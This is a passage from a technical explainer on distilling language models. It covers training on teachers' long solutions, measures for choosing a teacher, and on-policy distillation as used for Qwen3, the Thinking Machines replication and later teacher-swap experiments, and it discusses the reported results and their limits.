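The amount of training explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's long solutions. After only 8,000, even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45% on three mathematics tests, but after 16,000 it scored well above its starting point. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to score slightly above its starting point. Two of the smallest models never recovered. After 220,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

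DeepSeek trained its smallest student on 800,000 examples, about half of them mathematics, starting from a model that already specialised in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues found that such specialisation also reduces the disadvantage of training on long solutions.

The early drop looks much like what happened to the chatbots that copied ChatGPT, because the models learned the style of reflection before they learned to find mistakes. Before training, fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' answers contained any reflection, such as stopping to reconsider a step. After training on 8,000 solutions, about 75% did. Luo and colleagues then tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations. Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 30%. A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong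 too.

### A step the student cannot supply

A short solution can also be hard to learn from, if it leaves out something the student needs. Take this one:

48 × 52 = 50² − 2² = 2,496

It is correct, and it is a neat shortcut for anyone who knows that (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b². But the solution doesn't mention that rule, or that 48 and 52 are both 2 away from 50. A student that has never connected the rule with multiplication would give "50²" a very low probability as the next token. If that probability were 0.002, the loss on the token would be 6.2, and fine-tuning would raise the probability sharply.

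How much this student has to work out depends on where the solution stops. After "48 × 52 = 50² − 2² =", it only has to subtract 4 from 2,500, but after "48 × 52 =", it has to find the shortcut itself. Fine-tuning on the solution could even teach it a wrong rule, such as squaring a nearby round number and subtracting a small square. It might then calculate 46 × 53 as 50² − 3² = 2,491, when the answer is 2,438.

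A more teachable solution would be 48 × 50 + 48 × 2 = 2,400 + 96 = 2,496. It is less elegant, but the student can probably do every step. Many more examples of the shortcut could also work, because the student might eventually infer when the rule applies. That would be consistent with Luo and colleagues' larger students, which recovered with more data.

### Testing whether a student can finish the solution

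In *Beyond Imitation* (September 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They cut each of 1,000 correct solutions after 25%, 50% and 75% of its tokens. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each tried four times to finish the solution from each cut. Recovery at a cut is the share of its 12 tries that ended in a correct answer.

The smallest model initially had a low success rate on half of the solutions, called "fragile", and a high success rate on the other half, called "robust". The researchers matched the two groups by length. The table shows average recovery in per cent.

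| Student | All solutions | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0 | 48.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5 | 72.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9 | 84.8 | 99.1 |

For the smallest model, the gap between the groups was 66 points when the model saw a quarter of the solution, 49 when it saw half and 23 when it saw three quarters. So on many of the fragile solutions, it struggled with the earlier steps, as with the shortcut above, and could manage the rest once it was given those.

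The researchers sorted the solutions by the 0.6B model's success, so the groups were bound to differ for that model. Larger models are also better at mathematics in general, and none of the three cuts was at zero, where the student would see only the question. It is therefore hard to separate the ability to use a partial solution from the ability to solve the problem unaided in these results. The model's initial success rate and the solution's length together accounted for about 60% of the variation in recovery.

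Li, Guo and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning with training on the teacher's full probabilities, using reverse KL. On a set of hard problems, training on the probabilities scored 15.8 points higher than fine-tuning when the training solutions were fragile and 8.8 points higher when they were robust. The larger gain with fragile solutions makes sense if they contain a surprising step, because the probabilities also show the student which other steps the teacher could have taken.

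In a separate experiment, training with reverse KL raised the 0.6B model's score on olympiad problems from 21.2 to 25.5 but did not raise the 4B model's score. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the students' size. But they updated all the weights of the smaller model and only a small set of added weights in the larger one, so the training method could also be responsible.

### Unfamiliar but within reach

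A solution with low recovery may still be useful for training. If a student can already finish a solution from any point, it may have little left to learn from it. The most useful demonstrations probably contain steps that the student wouldn't usually take but could easily learn.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found a way to measure this from the student's own predictions. For each token in a solution they took two numbers. One is its surprisal, −log p, which is also the loss in supervised fine-tuning. The other is its rank among all the tokens the student could have chosen, where 1 is the likeliest. They divided rank by surprisal, and a low result is good. Three examples show how this works:

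| Token in the solution | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank / surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 19.5 |
| Unusual but plausible | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Out of reach | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 500 | 54 |

For a whole solution, they divided the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals, so that a few very predictable tokens wouldn't dominate the result.

Yang and colleagues had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's solutions separately. The ratio ranked the teachers in nearly the same order as the students' later scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Surprisal alone predicted the scores less well. For the student Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small's solutions were the most familiar of six sets, with an average surprisal of 0.55, but training on them led to a score of only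 47.6. GPT-OSS-20B's solutions were the least familiar, at 1.36, and led to a score of 42.7. Qwen3-8B's solutions were in between, at 0.65, but they had the lowest ratio and led to the highest score, 52.0.

The evidence covers only mathematics and students from two model families. But the ratio takes little compute, since it needs only one forward pass of the student over each solution, and a developer can use it to choose a teacher before training the student.

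## Teacher scores on the student's own attempts: Qwen3 and its replication

During training on worked solutions, a student always continues from another model's steps. R1's long solutions include mistakes and corrections, but a much smaller student makes different mistakes, and its training data contains no examples of how to continue after them.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token in them. Alibaba's Qwen team used this method to train the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025, and other developers have since used it to train their largest models.

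### How mistakes compound

Robotics researchers studied this problem before language model researchers did. In imitation learning, a controller learns to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering. If the driver always stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how many mistakes this can cause. If the controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in situations the expert gets into, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε, rather than the Tε we might expect.

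The square comes from the mistakes that follow the first one. Suppose a student writing an answer of T tokens picks a wrong token with probability ε at each position until its first mistake, which takes it into unfamiliar text where it picks only wrong tokens. A first mistake at position t then spoils the remaining T − t or so tokens. Summed over all positions, this gives about εT²/2 wrong tokens on average, as long as εT is small. If ε is one in 10,000, an answer of 100 tokens has 0.5 wrong tokens on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has 48. If the student recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

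Real students fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross and colleagues used a number u for the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a controller's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its mistakes add at most uTε to the total cost. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

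This better guarantee depends on a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, so Ross and colleagues collected training data from those situations. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a controller on the expert's recordings. The controller then acts by itself, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the controller reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new controller on everything collected so far, and repeats. It outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

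A teacher model can take the expert's place because it assigns next-token probabilities after any prefix, even one it would never have written. The method can fail when the prefix is very strange, because those probabilities may then be poor guidance.

### One round of training

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes a simple version of the method:

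1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the software records the probability S that the student gave each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and answer in a single pass, which gives the probability T that it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
3. The software scores each token as log(T / S).
4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student writes the next answers.

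The earlier example with three possible tokens shows what the scores look like. The last column weights each score by how often the student picks that token.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Score | Student × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.59 | −0.53 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.05 | +2.28 | +0.11 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −0.08 |

The last column adds up to −0.50, which is minus the reverse KL calculated earlier. This always holds, because log(T / S) = −log(S / T):

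Σ S · log(T / S) = −Σ S · log(S / T) = −reverse KL

Raising the average score therefore brings the student closer to the teacher. The highest possible average is zero, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. The first token is a good choice, but it gets a negative score because the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does.

A single update can move a logit the wrong way. Nine times out of ten, the student picks the first token, and that token's negative score lowers its logit. The logits of the other tokens then rise in proportion to the student's current probabilities for them, as Song and Zheng explain. The student gives the second and third tokens a probability of 0.05 each, so their logits rise equally, even though the second token is good and the third is bad. The student gets direct evidence about which of the two is better only when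 it picks one of them. Averaged over many picks, all three logits move the right way, by −0.08, +0.14 and −0.06 times the learning rate.

The advantage over reinforcement learning is that each token has its own score. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as plain arithmetic. Scores from the 235-billion-parameter teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the misguided steps, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those steps. The scores helped to locate the error, but they measure how likely a token is given the text before it, not whether the answer is right.

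The teacher can also score tokens before an answer is finished, so the student can train on partial answers. The teacher's single pass takes little compute compared with writing its own solution. Generating the student's answers can be slow, but Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, cut the time for 64 prompts from 80 seconds to 2 by processing them together. The training was still on-policy, because the student's weights didn't change until all 64 answers were finished.

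### One token, the top few or the whole vocabulary

The teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary anyway, so a developer can use more than one of them per position. The difficulty is storing and sending so many numbers. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000, the amounts are:

| Tokens compared at each position | Teacher probabilities per answer |
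|---|---|
| The one the student chose | 1,000 |
| The top 32 | 32,000 |
| The whole vocabulary | 150 million |

Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary gives the exact KL at each prefix. In the three-token example, every update would equal the average update, whichever token the student picked. The prefixes would still depend on the student's choices.

Comparing only the top few tokens is a compromise, and it matters which model's top tokens are used. Patiño and colleagues explain that developers using forward KL usually take the teacher's most likely tokens, while those using reverse KL take the student's. The student's list can omit a token that the teacher strongly prefers, which leaves that token out of the comparison.

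The probability outside the list also needs care. Suppose we keep only the teacher's top token in the example and use forward KL. The sum has a single term, 0.50·ln(0.50/0.90) = −0.29, and the student could lower it further by becoming even more confident in that token, which is the opposite of what it should learn. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, describes a way to avoid this. Its developers kept the teacher's top 32 tokens and combined all the others into one extra category. With one token and one such category, the example becomes:

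0.50·ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.50·ln(0.50/0.10) = −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

This correctly penalises the student for giving too little probability to the other tokens, but it can't show that the second token should get nearly all of that probability. The full forward KL was 0.81. With 32 tokens listed separately, the loss of detail is probably small at most positions.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two of these options on science questions, with the same student, teacher and training data. Forward KL on the top tokens produced higher scores than reverse KL at most points in training, and more varied predictions at every point. However, the reverse KL version used an estimate from the tokens the student chose, so the differences may come from the number of tokens compared as well as from the direction of the KL.

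### The two methods of 2023

Two groups developed on-policy distillation for language models at about the same time. Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their method Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). Its two main settings are the share of training answers that the student writes and the measure of distance from the teacher. With forward KL and no student-written answers, GKD is ordinary distillation on a fixed dataset.

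The teacher had 3 billion parameters, and the students distilled from it had 77 million to 800 million. Training the students on their own answers improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The smallest student did better after this training on 5% of a set of news articles, without human-written summaries, than after ordinary distillation on the whole set with the summaries.

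All these students had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on text of reasonable quality. Later developers have mostly kept this order, training on demonstrations first and token scores second.

The other method, MiniLLM, came from Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023). GKD treats the student's text as given and improves only the prediction at each position. MiniLLM also adjusts each token according to the scores of the tokens after it, since an early choice affects the rest of the answer. This is closer to the aim of matching the teacher on whole answers, but it caused three problems.

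Gu and colleagues found that their students began to give empty answers. The average score can't be above zero, so each extra token tends to lower the total, which favors short answers. Gu and colleagues fixed this by averaging the later scores instead of adding them up.

Some students, especially small ones, also learned to repeat phrases. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the teacher gives a high probability to another repetition, so the repetitive text scores well even though it is useless. Gu and colleagues reduced this by choosing tokens from a mix of the student's and the teacher's probabilities, with a 20% weight on the teacher's.

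The third problem was noise in the total, which depends on many random choices. They reduced it by calculating the immediate effect of each choice over the whole vocabulary. With these changes, students of up to 7 billion parameters beat those trained with standard distillation on all five sets of instructions.

Thinking Machines also tried counting the scores of later tokens but found no benefit, so its version credits each token only with its own score. The company calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. The repeated phrases show that likely text can still be bad. Ignoring later scores reduces this risk, because the student gets no credit for starting a repetition that will score well later.

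### Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, two of which were reinforcement learning. It trained the six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), these students first learned from answers written by larger models. They then wrote their own answers, and training brought their logits closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. This took about a tenth of the GPU hours that the four stages would have needed.

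The team also compared the second phase with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from demonstrations, and used only mathematics and programming questions. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
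| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning on every test, in a tenth of the computing time. But the comparison depends on how well the team ran the reinforcement learning, and *DAPO* shows that changes to the algorithm can raise scores a lot. The 1,800 hours for distillation also exclude the computing time for the teachers' own reinforcement learning, though a developer can spread that time over many students trained from one teacher.

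The Qwen team also claims that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems the student could solve. Its evidence is the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME 2024, this was 90.0% before the second phase, 90.0% after reinforcement learning and 93.3% after distillation. On AIME 2025, the figures were 83.3%, 83.3% and 86.7%. Each test has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem per test. The claim is plausible, because a teacher can make the student more likely to try steps it would otherwise almost never try, but two extra problems are very little evidence for it.

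The distilled student still did worse than both of its possible teachers, which scored 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024. The report doesn't specify which one the team used in this experiment.

### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the Qwen result with its own software. It fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 of the worked solutions that Guha and colleagues collected from QwQ-32B. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024. After about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, which used about 77,000 prompts, it scored 70%.

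The company had planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but the finished Qwen3-8B worked slightly better. This teacher was the same size as the student and differed from it only in its later training. The cost estimates still assume the 32B model, so they overstate the cost of scoring.

To calculate the savings, Thinking Machines estimated how many more demonstrations would have raised the score from 60% to 70%, without running that training. During fine-tuning, the score had risen by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts was multiplied by a given factor, and extending this trend gave about 2 million prompts. The estimate could be too low, because such trends often stall, or too high, because better-chosen demonstrations could have reached 70% with fewer prompts.

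The size of the saving then depends on which costs count. The amounts in this table are in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

| What counts | More demonstrations | On-policy distillation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations already exist | 15 | 1.7 | 9-fold |
| As above, without the teacher's scoring | 15 | 0.8 | 18-fold |
| The teacher must write the demonstrations | 49 | 1.7 | 30-fold |

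Thinking Machines gives the 18-fold figure as an estimate for GPU hours, because many processors can share the teacher's scoring efficiently. The 30-fold figure applies to a new task with no existing dataset.

All three figures cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Both routes also need the first 400,000 demonstrations, which took another 8.5 units of compute for the teacher to write and 3.8 for the student to train on. Including that stage reduces the 9-fold saving to about 3.4-fold and the 30-fold saving to about 4.4-fold. On-policy distillation still takes much less compute, but only as the last stage of a process that begins with demonstrations.

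The company didn't repeat Qwen's reinforcement learning run in this experiment. It took the figure of 17,920 GPU hours from the Qwen report and estimated that training on 2 million demonstrations would take about as much computing.

In a separate test, Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the base model on mathematics problems for 70 steps. It then used that copy to teach the original base model, which reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computing than reinforcement learning, partly because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

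This is the best evidence that token scores carry more information than a reward for the whole answer, because the teacher and student started with identical weights. The first run was still needed, because reinforcement learning had to try many ways of solving the problems to find a good one before there was anything to distill. Thinking Machines compares this to science, where discovering a result takes far longer than explaining it.

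The company even brought the student close to the teacher's AIME score by training it on a single problem, a limit involving cube roots. The student wrote 5,120 answers to it over 20 steps. Reinforcement learning on one problem often leads a model to memorise the final answer. When the teacher scores each token instead, the student can learn from each of the hundreds of different prefixes in an attempt.

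As a further check, Patiño and colleagues at Hugging Face trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student in its non-reasoning mode with on-policy distillation, which raised its AIME 2025 score by more than 39 points. Part of this gain probably came from an ability the model already had. In the Qwen team's tests, the same model scored 19.1 without reasoning and 65.6 with it, so the student may have mainly learned to work through problems in non-reasoning mode, where it had previously answered too quickly.

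### Restoring a skill that training had damaged

A model can also be its own teacher. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it fine-tuned the finished Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned many of the facts but became much worse at following instructions, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in 30% ordinary chat data, with answers written by Qwen3-8B, prevented most but not all of the damage.

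The company then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions about the documents and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | Company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
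| After 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Learning from the original model did not remove the new knowledge, even though that model had never seen the documents. The chat prompts were unrelated to the documents, so the training did little to alter what the student had learned about them. The student's score on the documents rose by five points, perhaps because it had become better at answering questions in general. These are single runs on one company's own test, so the five points may be partly noise. The recovery from 79 to 83 is also modest, because the chat data had already left little to recover.

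Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers and found that it got worse at following instructions, although this training might be expected to preserve its behaviour as well as on-policy distillation does. The likely reason is that each batch is a small sample whose token frequencies don't exactly match the model's probabilities, so every update shifts the model slightly. The remaining answers came from the original version, so the training gradually becomes off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays the same, so later updates can correct these shifts.

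### How other developers use it

Zhipu had the same problem on a larger scale when it trained GLM-5 with several rounds of reinforcement learning for different skills, because each round could damage what the model had learned before. The last stage was on-policy distillation, which Zhipu used to recover the lost skills quickly (*GLM-5*, 2026). The teachers were versions of the model from the end of earlier stages, and each scored the student's attempts at prompts from its own stage.

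Zhipu made a small change to the training software. It replaced the advantage that reinforcement learning calculates from a group of attempts with log(T / S) for each token, so it no longer needed large groups of attempts at the same question.

Xiaomi used the method to combine skills it had trained separately. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company fine-tuned one model, made specialist teachers from it with reinforcement learning, and then had a student learn from all of them. Each prompt went to the teacher for its subject. For some subjects, the best available teacher was the student's starting version. The student mostly kept those skills, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

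Like Zhipu, Xiaomi scores only the token that the student chose. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so Xiaomi also discards tokens where the difference is too large for the score to be reliable.

DeepSeek also combined specialists, but chose the most computationally demanding form of scoring. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, using reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, because the company wanted a more faithful comparison than a sample of tokens gives. Micius-Flash learned from four specialist teachers, using forward KL on the top 32 tokens. Developers therefore agree that the student should write the text, but differ on which probabilities to compare.

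In all of these cases the developer had full access to the teacher, and usually the teacher and student had the same origin and split text into the same tokens. This removes the two main obstacles to using a teacher's probabilities.

Matching the teacher exactly would also give the student the teacher's mistakes. Developers can avoid this limit by adding a reward for the result. By default, Xiaomi adds an advantage based on the whole answer to each token's score:

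log(T / S) + α · (advantage from the answer's reward)

The number α sets how much the reward counts. If a student reaches the right answer by a route to which the teacher assigns low probability, the token scores discourage that route but the reward encourages it. Agarwal and colleagues had tried a similar combination in 2023. They rewarded summaries that agreed with the original article, and their 250-million-parameter student's summaries became more factually consistent than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger.

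## When a stronger teacher does not help: experiments that swap the teacher

The Qwen team and Thinking Machines chose teachers that scored higher than their students, and the students improved. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, kept the student and the training method the same and changed only the teacher. In some of their experiments, a stronger teacher either failed to improve the student or made it worse.

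### Three comparisons

The students trained on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At each position in an answer, the training software used reverse KL to compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens. Li and colleagues then tested the students on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which are American school mathematics competitions. Among the models used, R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B are the two smallest DeepSeek-R1 students, and JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning.

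| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B in non-reasoning mode | Smaller gain |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning | Larger gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Little or no gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1-Math-7B) | Much larger gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
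| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell to about the same level |

In the first comparison, the two teachers were about equally accurate. The student was a base model, which has had only pre-training. Li and colleagues had trained the more effective teacher from another base model using only reinforcement learning, so they expected it to reason more like the student than the finished Qwen3-4B does. That is plausible, but this teacher had also been trained on the problems the student was now answering, which may have made its scores more useful.

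The second comparison tested whether extra reinforcement learning made a teacher more useful. R1-Distill-7B had scored almost twice as high as R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, yet the smaller model learned little from it. It learned much more from the version with extra training. A better teacher leaves more room for improvement, so Li and colleagues also calculated the gap recovery rate:

gap recovery rate = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

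A student that rises from 30 to 42 under a teacher that scores 50 has a rate of 60%. The teachers with extra reinforcement learning also produced higher rates, both in this experiment and in a similar one with Qwen3 models.

Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. When its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, was the teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, as we would expect from matching a weaker model. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, it fell to about the same level, along almost the same path, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. In the group's follow-up, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 59.1 on three mathematics tests, and the reported recovery rates imply about 73 for JustRL-1.5B, suggesting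 that reinforcement learning had added about 14 points.

The likely reason is that both R1-Distill models learned from the same demonstrations, so they continue a solution in similar ways. The larger one may differ only in making fewer mistakes, which a model a fifth of its size can't learn to do by matching its probabilities. If so, a 1.5B model that imitates R1-Distill-7B as closely as it can would end up near R1-Distill-1.5B.

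Li and colleagues proposed two conditions for successful distillation: the teacher and student should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher should have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in its own training. The second condition is hard to check in advance. If the teacher has had extra reinforcement learning, that is a reason to think it has such abilities. Otherwise, the main evidence is that the distillation worked, so the condition is partly circular.

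### An independent swap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with different teachers. Two of the teachers were finished Qwen3 models that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests, on which the student averaged 4.5 before training.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, ordinary training | Student, extreme scores capped | Student, all scores compressed |
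|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

With ordinary training, the larger teacher's student finished only 1.4 points behind the smaller teacher's, although Wang and colleagues describe the larger teacher as a failure. The gap recovery rates differ more, at 52% for the smaller teacher and 36% for the larger one. When the student was the finished Qwen3-1.7B instead of the base model, the larger teacher's student came out ahead, but only by about one point on average. The evidence that a teacher's extra 15 points can bring almost no benefit to a base student is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

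### Token overlap

During training, Li and colleagues compared the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position with the teacher's 16 most likely. Token overlap, the share of tokens that appear in both lists, rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs. It hardly changed when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher.

The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout, so the tokens that became shared during training must have been very unlikely. Rising overlap is probably a sign that the models are becoming more alike, rather than the cause of the better answers. Li and colleagues tried to test this by training on only some of the tokens. Training on the shared tokens alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's top 16, while training on only the unshared ones worked much worse. But reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so the unshared tokens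 should contribute little anyway, because they have almost no probability.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that training only at positions where the teacher and student disagreed led to more than twice the accuracy of training only where they agreed. This result and the earlier finding can both be true, because Li and colleagues selected tokens within each position, while this experiment selected positions. The two models can have the same three likely tokens at a position and still disagree strongly about which is best.

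High overlap doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the student's answers became long and repetitive while its overlap with the teacher stayed high. The two models mark the end of an answer with different special tokens. Training made the student's marker rare because the teacher gave it almost no probability, but the student almost never produced the teacher's marker, so it didn't learn to use it. Once an answer had begun to repeat itself, the teacher also gave further repetition a higher probability, a pattern Gu and colleagues had found in 2023. The problem disappeared when Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same marker or ignored these tokens during training.

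The same mismatch may have affected Li and colleagues' first comparison. The less successful teacher was also a finished Qwen3 model, while the other came directly from a base model and may have kept the student's marker. If so, part of the apparent difference in reasoning habits was a difference in formatting. The mismatch can't explain the results with the R1-Distill models. Zhang and colleagues also found that R1-Distill-1.5B learned well from JustRL-1.5B but not from a 7B DeepSeek model.

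### Why unlikely tokens are hard to learn

Zhang and colleagues explain the failures by how much probability the student gives to the tokens that the teacher prefers. Suppose the student picks a token to which it gave probability p, and the token's score is A. For a small learning rate η, they show that the update changes p by an amount between

η · |A| · p(1 − p)² and 2η · |A| · p(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p)² is 0.045 for a token with p = 0.05 and 0.001 for one with p = 0.001, so the same score changes the second token's probability about 45 times less. The student also picks the second token 50 times less often. Training may take far too long to make it common, even if the teacher strongly prefers it.

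Forward KL avoids this problem because it pushes up each token in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it, whether or not the student picks it. Zhang and colleagues used it only at positions where the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, and kept ordinary token scores elsewhere. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three sizes of Qwen3 student.

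R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher even though its scores contained useful information. When Li and colleagues averaged the scores over each answer, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher. But R1-Distill-7B produced much smaller updates to the student's weights. Li and colleagues suggest that its scores at different positions pushed the weights in different directions, so their effects partly cancelled out.

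They didn't test this, but Zhang and colleagues later showed that positions interfere with each other. When they updated the student on one position alone, the probability of the chosen token almost always moved in the direction set by its score. When they updated it on many positions at once, this happened only about half the time. However, they saw this with several pairs of models, so interference alone doesn't explain why one teacher succeeds and another fails.

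### A warm-up and better-matched prompts

If a student rarely picks the tokens its teacher prefers, training it on the teacher's demonstrations can make those tokens more common before on-policy distillation begins. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, the less successful teacher from their first comparison, write 200,000 answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the usable ones, then switched to on-policy distillation with about 30,000 other prompts. After this warm-up, the student began distillation with more overlap between its preferred tokens and the teacher's, trained more steadily and stayed ahead of a student that had skipped the warm-up. It had also received much more training, so the comparison doesn't show that a warm-up is the best use of a fixed budget.

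For small students, the warm-up fine-tuning may provide most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 400,000 worked solutions and then used on-policy distillation. Distillation added 5.1 points for the 8B student and 3.8 for the 4B student, but only 0.8 for the 1.7B student.

A simpler remedy is to word the prompts as in the teacher's own training. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, Li and colleagues changed only the instructions around each problem, such as how to mark the final answer, and the gap recovery rate rose from about 80% to about 85%. In another experiment, a student did better when trained on problems its teacher had practised on than when trained on similar ones. However, its predictions became much less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems. Overlap was lower in the run with the teacher's problems, even though the student did better,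 which is another reason not to judge training by overlap alone.

### Scores late in long answers

The teacher has to score text that the student wrote, and the longer an answer gets, the less it may resemble what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000.

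This is indirect evidence about the scores, because a teacher might be unable to rescue an answer but still recognise a bad next step. Answers of that length are also likely to be ones in which the student got lost. But the training runs showed a similar pattern. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, limiting answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training eventually became unstable. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions first became erratic near the end of its answers, and this then spread towards the beginning.

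*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found one way this can happen, in a simple navigation task where the teacher and student had learned to head for different targets. When the targets were 60 degrees or more apart, the student often moved into areas where the teacher's feedback was unreliable later in its path. Methods that used later scores to credit early moves then passed those errors back to the early moves. Crediting each token only with its own score, as Thinking Machines does, prevents this.

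### Training without the teacher's scores

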